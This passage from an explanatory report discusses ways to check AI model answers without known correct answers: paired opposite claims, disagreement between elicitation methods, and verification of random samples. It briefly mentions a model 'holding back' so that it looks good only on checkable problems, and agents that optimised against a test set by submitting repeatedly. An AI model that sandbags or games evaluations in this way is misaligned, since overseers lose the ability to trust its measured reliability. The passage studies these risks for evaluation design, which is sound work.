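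Gorbett and colleagues also show how to prove, without knowing the correct answers, that two models share some errors. They give both models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. Both claims can't be true, so those 6 pairs prove that the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs. The other 4 errors look like correct answers, so the method gives only a minimum and cannot show that two models are reliable.

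Comparing elicitation methods has the same weakness when they all work on one model. In Canavan and colleagues' fact-checking test, nearly every method tracked political leaning instead of accuracy. Only combinations of PCA probes avoided this mistake, and a majority vote among the methods would have rejected their answers. Disagreement between methods should therefore prompt an investigation, even when only one method differs from the rest.

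#### Problems that someone can verify later

Some of a model's answers can be checked later. An experiment may confirm a prediction, or a team may turn a research proof into a form that a computer can check. A developer can record the model's answers to such problems and count the errors once the results are in. Unlike checks for consistency and agreement, this compares the answers with something outside the models.

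If a model were wrong on 3% of problems, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). An error-free sample of 100 is therefore good evidence that the error rate on similar problems is below about 3%, though it would usually miss failures that occur once in 10,000 cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample like this before relying on consistency in a new field.

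The sample must resemble the problems that matter, which is hard to guarantee. Proofs that someone verifies within a year may be shorter or more conventional than the rest, and a model that is holding back might behave well on exactly those. The search for better methods also must not use the sampled problems. Wen and colleagues' agents could submit as often as they liked, which let them optimise against the test set.

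The checks that take less effort can help a developer decide which answers to verify. At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, about 103 of 1,000 answers would be inconsistent, and verifying those would uncover 35 of roughly 87 errors. The other 52 would be among the 897 consistent answers, and the developer could estimate how common they are only by verifying a random sample of those answers.
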